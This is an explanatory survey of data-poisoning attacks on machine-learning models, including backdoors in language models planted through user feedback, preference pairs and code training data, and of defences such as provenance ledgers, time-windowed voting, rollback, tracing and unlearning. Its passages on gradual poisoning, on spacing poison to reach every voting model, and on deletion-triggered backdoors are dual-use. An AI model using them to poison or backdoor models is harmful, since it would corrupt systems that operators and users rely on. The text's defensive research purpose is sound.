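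In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated users who prompted a model with 7 billion parameters to produce false statements and then voted for those statements. In one test, they tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real, using 200 malicious votes among 2,000 training examples. On multiple-choice questions, the model went from choosing the false answer 5% of the time to as much as 65%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

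Hillel and colleagues also varied the amounts of malicious and ordinary feedback in a test with false financial news. The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary examples, the model chose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poison. They suggest that the malicious votes all push the model in the same direction, and that ordinary votes don't counteract this because they concern other subjects. This differs from the hypersphere detector, where clean points counteract the poison.

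The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them malicious, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. With 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to introduce. After training on 2,000 examples, 10% of them malicious, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended tasks, perhaps because it could already produce the insecure pattern and training only had to make it do so more often.

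The training method also made a large difference. The main experiments used a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes, while direct preference optimisation compares pairs of answers. With direct preference optimisation, the figures for the invented animal were 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but 11% is far below the 65% in the main experiments. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap with direct preference optimisation when 10% of the pairs were poisoned. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference only partly affected their answers to new prompts.

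Hillel and colleagues trained on the votes only once. If a developer collected new votes after each update, a model that had already moved towards a false answer would probably give it more often, so malicious users would have more chances to reward it. Similarly, a shifted hypersphere accepts points it used to reject. But ordinary users might also see the false answer more often and vote against it, so a single round of training cannot show whether the error would grow or shrink.

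## Finding and removing poison after it has been stored

Some poison will get past any admission rule, and an operator may learn of it only months later, when a detector misses an intrusion or a user reports a strange answer. The options for repair depend on whether the operator kept the raw data, old versions of the model, or just the current one.

### What each kind of record makes possible

Suppose a keep-all hypersphere detector holds M points with mean c, and the operator identifies p poisoned points with mean q. The mean of the remaining points is

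(Mc − pq) / (M − p),

so removing the poison takes one subtraction. An average-out detector stores only its centre. To undo a poisoned point x that arrived u updates ago, the operator has to subtract

(1 − 1/n)^u × (x − c_old) / n,

where c_old is the centre just before x arrived. This requires the point, its place in the sequence and an old centre. Someone who has only the current centre cannot work backwards, because countless different histories lead to the same one. Neural networks have no such formula at all, so an exact repair means training again without the poison.

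Deleting the poison is not always enough. A detector displaced by poisoning also rejects normal points, so deleting the attack points still leaves the store without much of the recent normal data. When a model labels its own training data, the wrong labels it gave to other files also stay in the store. A full repair therefore starts from the last trusted model and repeats the admission decisions for everything that has arrived since, including the rejected data.

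| What the operator kept | Possible repair | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| All incoming data, with dates and sources | Repeat admission and training without the poison | Finding the poison |
| Accepted data only | Retrain without the poison | Wrongly rejected data are missing |
| Old model versions only | Return to an earlier version | Knowing which version is clean |
| Current model only | Further training or unlearning | Nothing clean to compare it with |

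An operator can keep old data for repairs without training on them, for example by training only on the latest month to follow drift and archiving a year of raw data.

### Recording where data came from

*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends a cryptographically signed, append-only ledger for such records, so that people can add entries but cannot secretly change old ones. The US National Security Agency wrote the guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operators should also compute a hash of the data, a short code that changes if the data changes. Anyone who revises an item should sign the revision, and the new version should go in as a separate entry. Before each training run, operators should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the database.

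These measures expose tampering with stored data, but not an email that was poisoned when it arrived, because its hash will still match. In that case, the operator can use the date and source in the ledger to find everything else the same party sent.

Dates can mislead when the data come from the web. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the content at an old address. The NSA guidance reports that gaining enough control to poison such a dataset can cost as little as $60. It is therefore safer to date an item from the day the operator first downloaded that exact content, which a saved hash can confirm.

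The guidance is less helpful for telling poisoning from drift. It assumes that slow change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack, and gradual poisoning exploits this assumption. It also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. This dilutes the poison's effect on a mean, but extra clean data made little difference to the backdoors in the near-constant study.

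If a model helps choose its own training data, the operator should record which version admitted or labelled each item. Otherwise, if a version turns out to be poisoned, the operator cannot tell which later decisions to redo.

### Measuring an attack by its dates

Reliable dates also make another defence possible. Attackers can often send more data or open more accounts, but they cannot send data last year. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore measure an attack by time and put no limit on the number of points. Earliness is how long ago the attack began, and duration is how long it lasted:

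earliness = (current period) − (period of first poisoned point) + 1

duration = (period of last poisoned point) − (period of first poisoned point) + 1

They assume that attackers cannot falsify the dates on data. An attacker can still choose when to send a data point, or block someone else's upload and resubmit it later.

Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains one new model in each period on the latest n periods of data. The latest k models then vote on every prediction the system makes, whereas the weekly detectors described earlier voted on which data to admit.

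Suppose k = 15, n = 3, and all 15 models agree on a prediction. An attack that began seven periods ago can have reached only the seven newest models, so the other eight still outvote them. If the attack began eight periods ago, it may have reached a majority.

An attack that lasts d periods can reach d + n − 1 models, because models trained shortly after it ends still use some of its data. With n = 3, five periods of poisoning reach seven models, too few to change the result of the vote, but six periods reach eight, which may be enough. A six-period attack has reached only six models when it stops and can first change the result two periods later, so an operator who sees no harm when an attack ends cannot assume that it failed.

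The guarantee is weaker when the models disagree. If the three oldest models already choose the same wrong answer, the vote is guaranteed to withstand only attacks that began within the last four periods. An attack that began four periods ago would still leave eight correct votes against seven wrong ones.

This reasoning holds for any type of model and any amount of poison because it assumes the worst about every model the attacker reaches. Operators can also apply it to past attacks. If today's vote is unanimous, an attack that changed the answer must have begun at least eight periods ago and lasted at least six.

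### How the vote performs on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested temporal aggregation on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published over the 71 months from February 2012 to December 2017. The models sorted headlines into 41 categories after training only on earlier months. The test covered the 91,329 headlines from the last 35 months.

A single model trained on the latest month classified 54.09% of headlines correctly, compared with 53.77% for the latest three months and 53.15% for the latest twelve. The effect varied widely by subject. Training on twelve months instead of one cut accuracy on world news from 59.00% to 25.56%, but raised it on travel from 52.30% to 62.26%.

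With one month of data per model and 24 models voting, accuracy fell only slightly. For a sizeable share of the headlines, Wang and Feizi could guarantee a correct answer against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. They calculated these guarantees from the votes, without running any attacks. A headline counted only if the system classified it correctly without an attack, so even perfect protection would have covered little more than half of the headlines.

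Adding more voters strengthened the protection but slightly reduced accuracy. Training each model on more months of data weakened the protection against attacks of a given duration, because each month of poison reached more models.

An attacker with enough time can reach every model in the vote, and does not need to be active every month when each model uses three months of data. Poison in months 1, 4 and 7 reaches nine of 15 models, and poison in five months spaced this way reaches all 15. Attackers therefore have to start early, but the vote gives no guarantee against those who do.

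Temporal aggregation also works as a retention window. With k = 15 and n = 3, one month's data can affect predictions for 17 months and then has no influence. If the data changes quickly, the oldest models in the vote may be badly out of date.

### Returning to an earlier version

The quickest repair is to restore an earlier version of the model. Pawlak and colleagues save a model's weights before each new task and test the model for poisoning afterwards. If they detect any, they restore the saved weights and skip the task. The test measures how far training moved the model's parameters. Poisoned tasks moved them further than clean ones, and the difference grew as more layers of the network were measured. A single clean task was enough to set the threshold.

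This approach suits an attack that does its damage in one update. Gradual poisoning makes it hard to decide how far back to go. Take the earlier example of an attacker who sends 16% of a server's requests to get the WebDAV exploit past an average-out detector with a window of 100,000 points. The formula for a limited attacker gives the following average positions, in a new calculation:

| Days since the attack began | Displacement, in radii | Does the detector accept the exploit? |
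|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | No |
| 7 | 0.109 | No |
| 14 | 0.156 | No |
| 22 | 0.177 | No |
| 24 | 0.180 | Yes |

An operator who tests the saved versions against the exploit will find that the day 22 version still rejects it. But in that version the centre has already moved 99% of the way to the attacker's goal, so if the operator restores it, the attacker needs only about one more day. The test shows when the attack succeeded, which can be long after it began. Here, more than half of the movement happened in the first week.

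Source records can narrow the search. If the operator identifies one account that took part in the attack, they know the attack had begun by the date of that account's earliest admitted point. Other accounts may have started earlier, so it is sensible to restore a model from some way before that date. The restored model will lack whatever the later one had learned about genuine change, unless the operator has the raw data and can retrain on the clean part.

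Operators may not need a completely clean version of a model to recover from poisoning. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies systems in which contributors train on their own data and send the server only model updates. The server usually needs many updates to recognise a malicious contributor, and by then the shared model is already poisoned. The paper's method, Crab, estimates how much the identified attackers influenced each saved version of the model. It returns to the most recent version in which that influence is below a set limit, then rebuilds from there using saved updates from the other contributors.

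Crab reduces storage by saving updates only from the training rounds in which the model changed most, and only from the contributors who mattered most in those rounds. Under certain assumptions, Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the recovered model can differ from one retrained from scratch. But an attacker who poisons the model gradually makes small changes, so choosing rounds by the size of the change might leave out useful evidence. *PDLRecover* (2025) points out that keeping old updates also puts privacy at risk, because the server can examine each contributor's history.

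### Tracing a failure back to its source

Poison can be much easier to find when the operator knows what the attacker wanted. In the 100-dimensional example, a clean point typically lies only about 0.09 radii from the centre in the direction of any particular exploit, so an attack point placed a full radius towards the exploit stands out.

Poison from a patient attacker is harder to find. Suppose the attacker places each point only 0.1 radii ahead of the moving centre, with ordinary scatter in every other direction. By the time the centre has moved 0.179 radii, the attack points lie between 0.1 and 0.28 radii towards the exploit, measured from the original centre. A cut-off low enough to remove them all would also remove the roughly 13% of clean points that lie more than 0.1 radii in that direction by chance.

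*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to trace a neural network's misclassification back to the training examples that caused it. The tool needs the misclassified input, the model and all the training data. It groups training examples by their effect on the model's parameters and discards groups that did not contribute to the error, until only the responsible examples remain. In tests with six types of attack, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples.

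A tracing tool that works on one kind of model can fail on another. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, tested the same method on a model that completes computer code, and it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned examples. Their own tool, CodeTracer, does not need any record of the training process beyond the data. It works in three steps:

1. A language model describes the unsafe behaviour in a reported code completion.
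2. A search finds the 500 training files that contain the most similar code.
3. The language model checks whether each of those files has the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer by hiding 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, or 140 poisoned files for one type of attack. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability. After they removed the files CodeTracer flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. Tracing one bad completion cost about $0.33.

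In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. But there were only 20 poisoned files, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. The operator could discard 40 clean files with little harm, but should not ban contributors on that evidence alone. Gao and colleagues assume that users report bad completions honestly. Because an attacker could file a false report to get someone else's data removed, Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review the reports.

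Tracing is harder when the training examples do not resemble the behaviour they cause. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for examples that weaken a language model's safety, whether or not anyone planted them. They compared the change each example would make to the model with the change that training on harmful answers would make. Using only the last layers of the network, they processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

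One test of the method used models that had learned to write insecure code and had then begun to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Given a random pair of code examples, one insecure and one secure, the method scored the insecure one higher 60.4% of the time for one model and 86.5% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test, removing the 20% of examples most closely aligned with unsafe answers reduced the success of one type of attack on the model's safeguards by up to 22%. Such scores can help analysts decide what to inspect first, but they are too uncertain to prove that a particular example or its supplier was to blame.

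Results on real systems may also be worse than those in tests. As *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains, nobody knows which examples in a real dataset are responsible for a model's behaviour, so researchers have to plant bad examples to measure how many a method finds. All of these methods also need a known failure to trace, so they can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

### Removing poison without retraining

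Unlearning is meant to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples, with much less computation than retraining. Researchers developed it largely for privacy, to honour people's requests to delete their data, but it could also remove poison.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on image and text classifiers under very favourable conditions. They gave each method the exact set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. None removed every kind of poison as well as retraining did.

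The results depended on what the poison was meant to do. In one experiment, 1,250 poisoned images among 50,000 reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 69.62%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.69%, close to the 89.24% of a retrained model. But the same method usually failed against attacks that made the model misclassify particular inputs, and an operator who checked only overall accuracy could miss that failure.

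Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. Poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of ordinary ones, so a small amount of computing may not be enough to move it back. The poison may also move the model in a direction that clean examples barely affect, in which case more clean training does not reverse the change. Experiments with simpler models supported both explanations.

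Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the operator had identified all the poison, and found that success varied with the type of attack and its settings. One method preserved the model's ordinary accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when removing 5,000. *DUP* (2025), by contrast, reports that combining a detector of poisoned text with a new form of unlearning removed backdoors from several language models while preserving their normal performance, even when the attacker adapted to the defence. Unlearning may therefore work against particular backdoors, but an operator would have to test it against the specific attack, and retraining from clean data is still more dependable.

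Retraining fails if the operator has not found enough of the poison, because the remaining examples can put the backdoor into the new model (Schoepf and Foster, 2024, *Potion*). If a search misses 3% of 250 poisoned documents, about eight remain. If it misses 3% of 10,000, about 300 remain, which is more than the 250 that were enough to make language models produce gibberish. Schoepf and Foster developed an unlearning method for operators who have found only some of the poison. It reduced the model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method they built on.

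### When deleting data sets off an attack

Deletion can also help an attacker. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attack that adds poison along with other points that hide its effect. The model behaves normally until the operator deletes the hiding points at the attacker's request, and then the poison takes effect. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) extends the idea to backdoors in image classifiers, using correctly labeled images. The backdoors stayed inactive until unlearning removed the images that suppressed them, and the attack worked with several unlearning methods.

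A retention window might have the same effect without a deletion request. If the attacker sends the hiding points first and the poison later, a rule that deletes the oldest data first will remove the hiding points while the poison is still in the store. None of these studies tested this, but the possibility is a reason to check a model as carefully after data are removed from the training set as after data are added. When a party asks for some of its data to be deleted, the operator can also train a trial model without any of that party's data and check whether it behaves differently from the model trained without only the requested data.
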